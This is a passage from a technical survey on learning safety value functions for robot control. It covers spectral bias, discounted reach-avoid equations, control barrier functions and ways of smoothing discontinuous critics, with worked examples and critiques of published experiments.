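Gradient descent tends to learn the slowly varying parts of a function first, which is called spectral bias. A jump is a difficult target because it contains waves of every frequency. For example, a step from −1 to +1 that repeats with period 2π is the sum:

(4/π) × (sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …)

The first 10 waves give a slope of about 13 at the jump, and the first 100 give about 127. A network that has learned only the slow waves therefore has a wide transition band, even if it could represent a much steeper function.

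Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, explain the delay with a simplified model of very wide networks. The error in each frequency component shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is the training time, η is the learning rate and λ falls rapidly as the frequency rises. If λ fell in inverse proportion to the square of the frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency would take 100 times as long to learn.

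Yang and colleagues tested value learning on a small problem with states between 0 and 1, two actions and randomly chosen piecewise-linear dynamics. After 400 passes through the data, a four-layer network fitted the optimal Q-function poorly, even when trained directly on the true values. A network three times as deep did no better, but the four-layer network fitted well after 2,000 passes. Giving the network sine waves of the state as inputs, known as Fourier features, produced a good fit within 400 passes. They also found that the optimal value function contains more high frequencies when the horizon is longer or the discount factor is closer to 1, so the long-horizon functions that matter most for safety may be the slowest to learn.

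Textbook-style accounts such as *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) treat spectral bias as an established property of deep networks. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that high-frequency errors often remain after the training loss has levelled off, so the critic may not have finished learning a steep boundary by then. The bias is weaker in ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, than in smoother ones.

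*Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines Fourier features with a mechanism that emphasises different frequencies for different inputs, and reports faster learning of high frequencies, including on discontinuous targets. *Fourier Residual Networks Achieve Spectral Accuracy for Discontinuous Functions* (2026) proves that a network built from waves can approximate a function with jumps very efficiently by confining its oscillations to ever smaller regions. The extension to higher dimensions is still open. These methods can narrow the transition band, but a continuous network's largest error is still at least J/2.

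High frequencies can also harm a critic, because bootstrapped targets are noisy. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) adds Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate faster as their degree rises, to a Q-network. Degree 8 gave the best final policy on the acrobot, but on cart-pole degree 4 worked well and degree 8 made performance collapse. The paper's explanation is that the cart-pole value function is fairly simple, so the extra terms fitted noise. The plots by Wissmann and colleagues cast doubt on whether the function is that simple, since they show jumps even for a successful policy. *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that neither more complex nor simpler critics consistently perform better.

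### Tests on stiff contact

Simulated collisions allow a controlled test because the simulator can make the same impact more or less abrupt. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) trained networks to predict the motion of a rolling die at three levels of contact stiffness, tuning the training separately for each. With plenty of data, training error exceeded the exact simulator's error by nearly ten times as much for the hardest contact as for the softest. Over 50 time steps, networks trained on 5,000 hard-contact trajectories predicted worse than networks trained on 50 soft-contact ones.

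Even the exact simulator made larger errors on hard contact when it started from noisy measurements, but this sensor noise accounted for only about half of the networks' training error. The contact was also unrealistically soft, since the ten-centimetre die sank 12 millimetres into the floor at the hardest setting. The simulated dynamics were therefore steep but continuous, so a network can fit poorly even without a true jump. The experiment tested learned dynamics rather than critics, but a critic for a robot that makes contact has to fit the consequences of the same impacts.

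More recent systems don't require the network to learn the jump. *ContactNets* (2020) learns smooth descriptions of the objects' geometry and derives the discontinuity from the laws of contact. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) detects collisions with ordinary geometric calculations and uses a network to predict the resulting motion. In *FlashNeRD*, Ataei, Nabian and colleagues (2026) made this approach more accurate over long predictions and up to 55 times faster. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports smaller prediction errors when the network is given explicit contact information.

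According to *Ostrich* (2026), gradients computed through stiff contact are still often biased, noisy or even of the wrong sign, and averaging them over random noise makes them less rough but adds bias. It is also harder to supply a safety critic with the location of the jump. Geometry can show where two objects touch, but the edge of the safe set depends on everything that happens afterwards, and the critic is trained to find that edge.

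## Can discounting remove the jump?

Discounting can remove a jump caused by an unstable equilibrium, like the one in the one-dimensional reach-avoid example. Older discounting methods also move the edge of the safe set. A newer method keeps the edge in place but makes the value near the edge so small that a critic's errors can easily exceed it.

### The older equations

Each update of the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues, introduced in the first section, shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore takes at most 44 updates at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. The formulation in a forerunner, *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, also has a continuous solution that repeated updates can find.

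The equation gives the current margin a weight of 1 − γ, so a good margin now can outweigh a later failure. If the margin is 1 for the next k steps and −1 from then on, whatever the controller does, the true value is −1, but the equation gives 1 − 2γᵏ. This is positive, and the state is wrongly classified as safe, when the failure is at least 69 steps away for γ = 0.99 or at least 693 steps away for γ = 0.999.

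In reach-avoid problems the error goes the other way. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, train a critic for a four-legged robot on the reach-avoid version of the equation. With the signs used here, it is:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ margin(s), r(s) } + γ min{ margin(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }

Outside the target, r(s) is negative. This lowers the value, so states from which the controller can succeed may get a negative value. In the one-dimensional example, the controller succeeds from every state between −2 and 0.5. Solving this equation for the example gives an upper edge for that interval that is too low by about 1.25 at γ = 0.95, 0.77 at γ = 0.99 and 0.04 at γ = 0.999.

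Both errors disappear as γ approaches 1, so engineers train at a low γ first and then raise it in stages, starting each stage with the critic from the previous one. *λ-Reachability*, a 2026 paper on humanoid robots, also relies on this limit. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the discounting in the 2019 equation as ad hoc.

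Raising γ also brings back the steep slope. Let L be the larger of the Lipschitz constants of r and the margin, and let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, with L_f at least 1. If V has constant K on the right-hand side of the reach-avoid equation, the left-hand side has a constant of at most (1 − γ)L + γL_fK, provided that K is at least L. Setting this equal to K gives:

K = (1 − γ)L/(1 − γL_f)

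The formula requires γL_f < 1. In the example, where L = 1 and L_f = 1.01, the bound is 1.2 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 the condition fails, and the formula gives no finite bound. The older equation can therefore remove the jump too, but only at discount factors that misplace the edge of the set.

### Discounting the margins themselves

In their 2022 paper on infinite-horizon reach-avoid games, Li and colleagues proposed a value function that avoids this choice, and they developed it further in 2024. Instead of mixing present and future margins, it multiplies each one by γ to the power of the step at which it occurs. A trajectory that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on gets this score at step t:

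min{ γᵗ r(sₜ), lowest γᵏ margin(sₖ) for k from 0 to t }

The value is the highest score at any step, under the best control and the worst disturbance. With γ = 1, it is the ordinary reach-avoid value. Three properties follow for γ below 1.

**Discounting does not change the positive region.** Multiplying a number by γᵗ does not change its sign, so a score is positive exactly when the trajectory is in the target at step t and has not failed by then. Without a disturbance, the value is positive exactly when some sequence of actions achieves this. With a disturbance, the argument also requires a limit on how long the disturbance can delay arrival, and the 2022 proof assumes one. Otherwise, γᵗ could push the worst-case score down to 0 even if the system always arrived eventually.

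**The update is a contraction.** Waiting one step multiplies every later term by γ, which gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ margin(s), max{ r(s), γ × max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }

If two candidate functions differ by at most D, the terms that contain them differ by at most γD. Taking a maximum or minimum with the same r and margin, or optimising over actions or disturbances, cannot increase this difference. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution. The false solution described earlier, with the value 0.4 at every state to the right of the jump, no longer satisfies the equation. Where r is negative, one update lowers those values to at most 0.4γ, a second lowers them to at most 0.4γ², and further updates bring them towards 0.

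**The value is Lipschitz if γL_f is below 1.** As in the argument for discounted sums, two copies of the system that start a distance d apart and receive the same actions and disturbances are at most L_fᵗ × d apart after t steps. After discounting, their values of r and the margin therefore differ by at most:

L × (γL_f)ᵗ × d ≤ L × d

Taking minima and maxima over the steps preserves this bound, so V has Lipschitz constant L. A discounted sum of rewards under the same condition has the larger constant L_r/(1 − γL_f), because the differences in its terms add up over time, whereas V depends on a single term.

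The 2022 and 2024 papers both prove this theorem, with the same condition and the same constant. In the 2024 proof, Li and colleagues assume that the controller and the disturbance each have an optimal policy. The 2022 proof is more general for a game between the two, because it uses strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal and lets the disturbance react to the controller's actions without knowing future ones.

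If r and the margin are bounded, the value cannot jump even when γL_f is above 1, although its slope can be infinite. As with discounted sums, the value is Hölder continuous with exponent ln(1/γ)/ln L_f.

A shorter time step does not make the condition easier to meet. Halving the step brings L_f closer to 1, but γ applies twice as often, so a fixed γ also discounts twice as fast per second. At any step size, scores must fade faster than trajectories separate. If the gap between trajectories grows by 15% per step, γ has to be below 0.87, and a failure 60 steps away then has less than 0.03% of its original weight.

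### The one-dimensional example with discounting

In the example, a trajectory that starts a distance δ to the left of 0.5 is δ × 1.01ᵗ away from 0.5 after t steps. Its best undiscounted score is 0.5, at the state −1.5, which is 2 away from the balance point. It gets there after t = ln(2/δ)/ln 1.01 steps, or about 532 steps for δ = 0.01. Discounting multiplies the score by:

γᵗ = (δ/2)^β, where β = ln(1/γ)/ln 1.01

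The value is therefore about 0.5 × (δ/2)^β. At γ = 0.95, the controller scores slightly better just before it reaches −1.5, and the table allows for this.

| γ | β | Value at δ = 0.01 | Value at δ = 0.1 | Value at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.0024 | 0.024 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 5.15 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 |

The theorem guarantees a Lipschitz value function for γ below 1/1.01, or about 0.9901, which is where β passes 1. At γ = 0.999, the value function is continuous but rises so steeply at the edge that a critic with Lipschitz constant 10 would have an error of at least 0.11 somewhere nearby. At γ = 0.99, the slope there is only about 0.25, so an ordinary network could represent the function easily. At γ = 0.95, the function is even flatter, but a state 0.01 inside the set has a value below 10⁻¹², far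 smaller than any realistic critic error.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a function is positive inside a set, zero or negative outside it, and has Lipschitz constant L, then its value at a distance δ inside the edge is at most L × δ. With L = 1, the limit at δ = 0.01 is 0.01. The undiscounted value of 0.5 there is a larger margin, but a continuous critic cannot make full use of it because the critic's error at the jump is at least 1 or arbitrarily close to it. The additional loss at γ = 0.95 comes from discounting more heavily than the Lipschitz theorem requires. This loss extends far into the set, where the value is only 0.015 even at δ = 1.

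### States with a value of exactly zero

The discounted value no longer differs strongly between success and endless waiting. If the system never fails from a state but can never reach the target, every r(sₜ) on its trajectory is zero or negative, so no score is positive. But because r is bounded, γᵗ r(sₜ) approaches 0 as t grows, and the discounted margins stay positive, so the highest score is exactly 0.

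In the example, this applies to every state from 0.5 upwards. The undiscounted value at 0.5 is −1.5, but the discounted value is 0 for every γ below 1, so it does not approach −1.5 as γ approaches 1. Any positive error in the critic gives such a state a positive value, which classifies it as a state from which the controller can safely reach the target.

A state from which failure is certain has a negative value, but this value can also be close to 0. If failure is k steps away and r is −1 until then, the value is at least −γᵏ⁻¹. At γ = 0.95 and k = 100, a critic error of about 0.006 is enough to make the learned value positive.

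A threshold above zero protects against these errors but excludes good states. Suppose the critic's error is at most 0.01, so the filter accepts only states with a score above 0.01. In the example, even a perfectly accurate critic would then reject a strip about 0.04 wide at γ = 0.99 and 0.93 wide at γ = 0.95. The second strip is more than a third of the whole set.

In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues build a similar buffer into training with conservative Q-learning, which penalises high critic outputs. A penalty p lowers the exact solution by at least p and at most p/(1 − γ), so states whose original value was exactly 0 get −p or less. At γ = 0.99, the reduction can be anywhere from p to 100p, which makes the penalty's effect hard to predict.

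One test of the penalty used a simulated game with three carts and six state variables. From starting states that the critic accepted, the controller succeeded in 85.4% of trials without a penalty, 88.4% with a penalty of 0.01 and 91.3% with a penalty of 0.05. The accepted region shrank to 99.7% of its original size with the smaller penalty and 82.5% with the larger one. Even with the larger penalty, almost 9% of trials from accepted states failed. Training times also differed, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

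The problem is worse when the task is only to avoid failure. Li and colleagues handle this case by setting r to −1 everywhere, and prove that the value is then 0 on the safe set and negative elsewhere. In the same cart system, 79.2% of the states that a critic classified as safe stayed safe for 600 steps. If γ was 0.99, as in the main experiment, a state that fails at step 600 has a value between −0.0025 and 0, which the critic has to distinguish from exactly 0. Network size and training may also have limited the critic's accuracy.

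### Choosing the discount factor in practice

Both papers report problems with a small γ. In the 2022 paper, even a table of values on a grid, without a neural network, gave somewhat different sets for different discount factors, although by the theorem they should be identical. Li and colleagues suggest that high powers of a small γ are hard to distinguish from zero. In 2024, Li and colleagues add that numerical errors can make the computed value of a late arrival negative, so the learned set becomes too small. They also warn that a large γ can cause discontinuities and destabilise training. For bounded margins and Lipschitz dynamics, these discontinuities would strictly be very steep slopes, but both are similarly difficult for a network.

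They chose γ = 0.95 for a drone race and a simulated overtaking manoeuvre on a highway. A small γ also favours policies that reach the target quickly, and in their tests the average time to the target rose with γ. Speed is useful in a race, but a faster route can pass closer to obstacles. Suppose one route reaches the target in 10 steps with an undiscounted score of 0.1, while another takes 100 steps and arrives with r = 0.5. At γ = 0.95, the short route scores at least 0.06 and the long one at most 0.003. The controller would therefore choose the short route, even if the long one kept much further from every obstacle.

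The 2024 paper also found that the critic loss (the mean squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation) fell fastest when γ was small enough to make the value Lipschitz. Li and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz continuity "appears to accelerate" learning. They also argue that their method needs 1/N of the computing time of an older method that raises γ in N stages, because it solves one equation instead of N.

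The comparison of losses is weak evidence for the effect of Lipschitz continuity itself, because lowering γ also speeds up the contraction and moves many of the true values closer to 0. When most values are close to 0, a critic can have a small squared error and still get many signs wrong. A stronger test would compare how accurately each critic finds the edge of the set after the same amount of training.

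The two kinds of discounting are easy to mix up. In their appendix, Zhong and colleagues prove that a value function is Lipschitz in the robot's physical parameters, such as its payload and the friction of the floor. But the proof concerns the value function that discounts each margin, while they train the robot's critic on the older equation, whose solution can have the wrong sign. The theorem therefore does not explain the trained filter's success. The filter was still useful in simulation, where the robot collided in 1.11% of trials with the filter and a recovery policy, and in 10.35% with its fast walking policy alone.

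### Discounting and control barrier functions

*A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examines how discounting affects a value function that a filter is supposed to use inside the safe set. In continuous time, the discounted worst margin multiplies the margin at time t by e^(−λt), with rate λ > 0. If the system can stay safe forever, this product approaches 0, so the value is 0 throughout the safe set. The gradient is also 0 there, so a filter cannot use it to determine which actions bring the system closer to the edge.

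This contradicts a remark in the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues, who suggest that their avoid-only value function could serve as a control barrier function. A control barrier function needs a region where it is positive, and this function has none. In theory, a filter could still keep the value at exactly 0, but it would have no room for error.

Multiplying by e^(λt) instead would make the equation match the condition for a control barrier function. However, this gives later margins more weight, and over an infinite horizon the value can become unbounded or discontinuous. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly concludes that no discount factor meets the requirements of both learning and control barrier functions, so learning such a function online in this way remains an open problem.

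Choi and colleagues avoid the conflict by looking backwards in time. They choose a starting set and find the states that the system can reach only by passing through it. Discounting the past gives a value that is positive on this region and 0 outside it. The value is Lipschitz if the discount rate is greater than the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, where both are now rates per unit of time. Wherever the value has a gradient, it also satisfies the condition for a control barrier function.

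The region does not always keep the system safe, because its boundary can have corners through which the system escapes. This happens with a circular starting set for a simple system whose state is a position and a velocity. Choi and colleagues therefore train a network to find a differentiable function that lies above this value and satisfies the barrier condition. In the circular example, the quantity that must never be negative on the boundary fell to about −0.0002, a small violation that means the result still needs a formal check. The method also finds a region that the system can stay in forever, but not necessarily the largest one.

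El-Hajj and colleagues study the task of reaching a target in continuous time, using a discount that preserves the sign of the value. They prove that the value is Lipschitz with a time limit and continuous without one. Under their sign convention, the value is negative at states from which the system can enter the target. Without a time limit, the value is again exactly 0 at states from which the system cannot enter the target, so a filter has to require a strictly negative value.

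A discounted value can keep the sign of the undiscounted value and still jump. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted value that gives a reward only at the first safe arrival. It is positive for the same states as the undiscounted value of the same policy. But if nothing is random, it is piecewise constant, like the swimmer's value, and jumps wherever the number of steps to arrival changes.

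### Learning the value and its derivative

The Lipschitz theorem requires Lipschitz dynamics as well as discounting. Discounting makes the jump smaller for the puck at the wedge but cannot remove it. The theorem also does not apply to failure labels, because they make L infinite.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, test a learned filter on a system with such contacts. They train one network to estimate the safety value and another to estimate how quickly the value changes under each action. The filter then chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies:

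rate of change of V + α × V ≥ 0

The user sets α, and a larger α lets the system approach the edge of the safe set faster. The method chooses the action by solving a quadratic program (QP), and it learns from recorded transitions without a model of the dynamics.

Their discounting is a continuous-time version of the 2019 equation, so it can give states the wrong sign. They reduce this error by lowering the discount rate during training, which is equivalent to raising γ from about 0.905 to 0.9999 per step. At the final setting, the earlier example with margins of 1 and −1 gets the wrong sign only if the failure is more than about 6,900 steps away. But the condition γL_f < 1 then holds only if gaps grow by at most 0.01% per step, so it guarantees a Lipschitz value only for systems with almost no instability.

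Kim and Kim prove that each network's update is a contraction if the other network's estimate stays fixed. This does not prove that the two converge when they train together. The derivation also assumes that the true discounted value is differentiable. Kim and Kim defend this assumption by saying that most networks use smooth activation functions, but smooth activations in the critic do not show that the true value is differentiable.

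In a test with a known solution, a system with a position and a velocity had to keep its position between −1.4 and 1.4. The learned functions matched the exact ones for four time steps, including at corners, where the derivative jumps. The value itself changes gradually, as it does for the braking car. The test therefore shows that the method can handle corners, but not whether it can handle a jump in the value.

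The test with contacts used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must keep its body upright and above a minimum height. The filter reduced failures during training and helped the robot learn its task faster than the alternatives did. In 0.2343% of a million calls to the trained filter, or about one in 427, no available action satisfied the condition. In those cases, the filter used the action with the best estimated rate of change. This never happened in a million calls on each of three systems without contacts.

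Kim and Kim take the Hopper result as evidence that their assumptions are reasonable in practice. The result shows that a smooth critic can be useful for a robot with abrupt contacts. But the true value function for Hopper is unknown, so the experiment cannot show whether that function jumps in the states the robot visited, or how far the critic's values were from the true ones in those states.

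## Can smoother failure labels or added noise remove the jump?

Discounting does not remove a jump that comes from failure labels. Robots that rely on cameras often have only these labels to learn from, because a person can easily tell from an image whether a bag has spilled, but not how close it is to spilling. Engineers can train a smoother margin function from the same labels, or average the value function over random noise. Both methods can make the value function less steep, but they can also change which states count as safe.

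### Learning failure from images

Nakamura and colleagues built a safety filter for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how it changes after each action. People label recorded images as safe or failed. A classifier then learns to give latent states a score above 0.75 if they come from safe images and below −0.75 if they come from failed ones. This score, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1, is the margin function. Later filters, such as the one in *When World Models Lie*, also learn the margin from labels in this way.

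The classifier is a neural network, so its output is continuous, but it rises from near −1 to near 1 over a very short distance and is almost flat elsewhere. The worst future margin is therefore close to 1 from every state in the safe set, even when the system will only just avoid failure.

This is a problem for a filter based on a control barrier function, as the braking car shows. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second, and every 0.1 seconds the filter requires the next value to be at least 90% of the current one. With the signed distance as margin, not braking lowers the value by about 1 metre per step. The filter allows this when the value is 10 metres, but requires about half of the maximum braking at 5 metres and about 90% at 1 metre. With a classifier as margin, the value is about 1 in all three cases, so the filter does nothing until the next step would leave the safe set,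 and then it brakes fully.

Nakamura and colleagues found the same effect on a simulated car that steers between obstacles. They computed the value on a grid with the exact dynamics, so errors in a critic cannot explain the result. All the sampled actions had similarly high values with a classifier margin, but about half had visibly lower values with a smoother margin.

### How the margin limits the slope of the value

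Nakamura and colleagues also prove a bound for the discounted safety equation from the first section. Let L_m be the Lipschitz constant of the margin and L_f that of the dynamics. If γL_f is below 1, then:

Lipschitz constant of V ≤ L_m × max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }

The proof resembles the earlier argument for the reach-avoid equation. If V has Lipschitz constant K, comparing two nearby states under the same action shows that K is at most the larger of L_m and (1 − γ)L_m + γL_fK. Solving for K gives the theorem.

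Halving the slope of the margin halves this bound. But multiplying the whole margin by ½ does the same, and a filter with a threshold of zero would still make the same choices. The useful quantity is therefore the slope relative to the range of values. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a smooth margin is sufficient under these conditions but may not be necessary.

Nakamura and colleagues list γ = 0.995 for their critic, so the theorem applies only if gaps between trajectories grow by at most 0.5% per step. Even their simulated car violates this under ordinary straight-line distance in position and heading, because two cars with different headings move apart, and the gap can grow by about 5% per step (L_f ≈ 1.05). Counting one radian of heading as 20 units of distance would satisfy the condition, but the bound would then allow the value to change 20 times as fast with heading.

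Nakamura and colleagues warn that their assumptions may not hold in the latent space of a world model, whose continuity properties are poorly understood. They add that contact can make L_f large and the bound weak. At the wedge in the earlier example, L_f is infinite. A smooth margin also does not remove a jump caused by the lack of discounting. In the reach-avoid example of Li and colleagues, the jump occurs even though both margins are Lipschitz.

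### Training a smoother margin

To smooth the margin without new labels, Nakamura and colleagues adapt a gradient penalty from Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator. The training loss has three parts:

- The first raises the average score of safe latent states relative to failed ones.
- The second penalises the squared difference between the length of the margin's gradient and a target β, at random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states.
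- The third penalises scores with the wrong sign.

β is 0.1 in simulation and 0.02 on the robot. The penalty encourages a gentle slope but does not guarantee a Lipschitz bound. The points where it acts also may not correspond to any real scene.

In simulation, the largest change in the margin within a single time step fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but safe states misclassified as failures fell from 2.5% to 0.6% of all states, while failures misclassified as safe rose from 0.63% to 1.0%. Missed failures are the more dangerous error, and they rose from about 5% to roughly 7% of all failures.

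If the new margin had the correct sign everywhere, the undiscounted value would give exactly the original safe set. With the discounted equation, the size of the margin also matters. In the earlier example, where the margin drops from 1 to −1 at failure, the value at γ = 0.995 is wrongly positive if the failure is at least 139 steps away. A smooth margin may be only slightly negative at a failure. If it falls steadily from 1 to −0.1 and stays there, the value is wrongly positive when the failure is only 38 steps away. The positive thresholds that Nakamura and colleagues use reduce this error.

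Nakamura and colleagues also change the critic's training data. A safety critic normally learns from the actions of the safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. The filter must then evaluate the task policy's actions, which are rare in that data, so they take half of the data from each policy. For the task policy's half, the training target uses that policy's next action instead of the safest one. This may lower the value of states from which only the safety policy could avoid failure, so the critic no longer estimates the safety value function exactly.

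### Which component helped?

The simulated car had to pass two round obstacles using camera images and its heading. On the real robot, each filter ran 20 times from each of three starting positions. The robot's task policy had learned from safe and unsafe demonstrations. Without a filter, it spilled the sweets in 62% of trials. For the car, the table gives the average size of the filter's corrections to the turn rate and the percentage of runs without a collision. For the robot, it gives the percentage of trials in which the arm lifted the bag safely or stalled without lifting it.

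| Filter and margin | Car: correction | Car: no collision | Robot: safe lift | Robot: stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Switching, classifier | 1.5 | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| Switching, smooth margin | 2.0 | 100% | 38% | 62% |
| Barrier, classifier | 1.3 | 97% | 38% | 62% |
| Barrier, smooth margin | 1.1 | 100% | 80% | 20% |

Nakamura and colleagues report that their method makes interventions 45% smoother, based on a drop in the average correction from 2.0 to 1.1. Both averages come from filters with the smooth margin. Compared with the older switching filter, which uses a classifier, the reduction is 27%. The average covers only the steps on which a filter intervened, so a filter that makes many small corrections can score better than one that makes a few large ones.

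The robot results show the effect of each component more clearly. The success rate was at most 38% for the smooth margin with a switching filter and for the barrier filter with a classifier, but 80% for the smooth margin with the barrier filter. All three filters prevented every spill, so the gain came entirely from fewer stalls. Most of it came from one starting position, where success rose from 0% without a filter to 100%. From another, where the task policy's behaviour varied, the combined filter still stalled in 60% of trials. Zero spills in 60 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

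Nakamura and colleagues tested the mixed training data separately, using a fixed, unsafe lifting motion. Without the task policy's data, the filter allowed erratic movements, and 20% of trials ended in a spill. They did not measure how much the mixed data contributed to the 80% success rate.

Chuang and colleagues compared the two types of filter on a simulated robot hand whose margin was a distance, so it was already smooth. Holding a rubber duck, the unfiltered hand reached 92.1% of its goals and dropped the duck in 9.1% of attempts. With a switching filter, it reached 79.3% of goals and dropped the duck in 8.2% of attempts. With a barrier filter, the figures were 87.4% and 6.6%, or 82.0% and 4.8% at a more cautious setting. The best filter was a network that added a correction directly to each action, with 91.3% of goals reached and 4.5% drops. It was trained with a reward for every step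 before a drop, and the reward was smaller for larger corrections. At run time, this filter does not compare the values of neighbouring actions, so a flat value function affects it less.

### Replacing a classifier in a motion planner

Classifiers cause similar trouble in motion planning. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) studies a planner that moves a seven-jointed arm by following gradients in a latent space. The original planner avoids obstacles by adding a penalty based on a collision classifier. The penalty's gradient is almost zero far from an obstacle and very large next to it, so the planner often gets stuck.

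A learned barrier B replaces the classifier. Training pushes B to at least 1 at safe positions and at most −1 at collisions, and limits how much B may fall in one planning step. The planner first takes a step towards the goal. If B falls by more than the limit, the planner then moves along the gradient of B until the limit holds approximately.

With one fixed obstacle, this planner succeeded in 75.6% of tests, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings. With four possible obstacle positions, it succeeded in 83.8%. But with random obstacles its success rate fell to 33.0%, while the original classifier planner had achieved 70.5% on random scenarios. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the fall partly to training data from a planner that ignored obstacles. During planning, B averaged −0.28 before each correction, so the planner was often already in a region that B marked as unsafe. The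 condition is easy to satisfy there. If B may change by 5% per step, a move from −0.28 to −0.26 is enough.

The improvement with a fixed obstacle may not come from smoother values, because the new method also separates safety from goal-seeking and trains on pairs of consecutive states. Its training target still contains a jump, since no continuous function can be at least 1 on one side of a collision boundary and at most −1 on the other. The positive region of B does not reliably match the safe set either. An independent geometric check found collisions in 18% of the plans at the best fixed-obstacle setting.

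### When the latent state hides the danger

No margin can separate safe states from failures if the latent state omits what distinguishes them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball in a maze, where the camera showed a block that the ball's motion sensors did not register. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

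In the world model's latent space, the two scenes of a pair were typically about 0.00001 times as far apart as scenes from different pairs, although their block positions were far apart in the maze. The world model had in effect turned a gradual physical difference into a jump, because a score that separated the two scenes would need an enormous slope in the latent space.

Mootz and colleagues set the filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The filter on the world model's latent state separated none of the pairs and refused 30% of safe actions. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped. A filter on a separate encoder, trained only on the labels, separated 86% of the pairs and refused 16% of safe actions. The planner reached 72% of reachable goals with this filter and 39% with the one on the world model's latent state. The experiment covers one maze and one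 world model, but it shows that smoothing the margin cannot recover a safe set that the latent state no longer represents.

### Averaging the value over nearby states

Another way to reduce the slope is to replace the value at each state with its average over random nearby states. Suppose V jumps by J and is flat on both sides, and the random shifts are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The average equals the lower value plus J times the probability of landing on the higher side. It is steepest at the jump, where its slope is:

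J/(σ × √(2π))

For J = 2 and σ = 0.01, this gives the earlier slope of about 80. Reducing the slope to 2.5 would require σ = 0.32, or 32 centimetres if the state is a position in metres.

*CROP* (2021) proves a general version for Q-functions. If all values lie between V_min and V_max, averaging the Q-function over Gaussian shifts of the state gives it a Lipschitz constant of at most (V_max − V_min)/σ × √(2/π). This bound is about 160 in the example, twice the steepest slope of a single smoothed jump across the whole range. It holds for any number of state variables and any dynamics.

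Averaging generally changes the safe set. The zero line stays in place if the edge is straight and the values on the two sides are equally far from zero. With values of 0.5 and −1.5, as in the earlier reach-avoid example, the line moves 0.67σ into the safe side, which is cautious. With 1.5 and −0.5, it would move the same distance into the unsafe side.

More noise makes the averaged function smoother, but it can also hide larger unsafe regions completely. If V is −1 in a strip narrower than about 1.35σ and 1 everywhere else, the average is positive even in the middle of the strip. In six dimensions, the same happens to an unsafe cube with sides shorter than about 3.2σ.

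### Adding noise to the system or its actions

Harder and Peitz add Gaussian noise to the state just before each application of the dynamics, instead of averaging the finished value function. They prove that the expected discounted return is then differentiable if the reward is bounded and differentiable, even if the dynamics are discontinuous. At the wedge, the noise makes it uncertain on which side the puck will arrive, so the expected return changes gradually with the puck's position. Noise that acts only after the impact, as in the earlier table of jumps, would not have this effect.

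The result does not cover failure labels, because they are not differentiable. It also allows very steep slopes. For rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, the gradient formula gives a bound of about 7,900 on how much future rewards can contribute to the slope.

The new value function describes the noisy system. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it can usually push the system into failure from any state. There is then typically no state from which failure can be avoided forever with certainty, and a designer has to settle for a low probability of failure over a limited time. If the noise is absent from the real system, that probability does not determine whether a particular state is in the real system's safe set.

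Maran and colleagues analyse noise in the actions. In their version of imitation learning, the system adds independent noise to each of the expert's actions before executing it. Averaging over the noise smooths the Q-function as a function of the action, even if the original Q-function jumps. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, they prove:

J(noisy expert) − J(noisy imitator) ≤ Q_max/(σ(1 − γ)) × average distance between the two policies' actions

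Here Q_max is the largest absolute Q-value, and the distance is between the actions before the noise. The theorem does not assume that the dynamics, reward or policies are smooth. But the constant can reach 100,000 with rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1. The average distance must then be below 0.002 for the bound to be tighter than 200, the largest possible difference.

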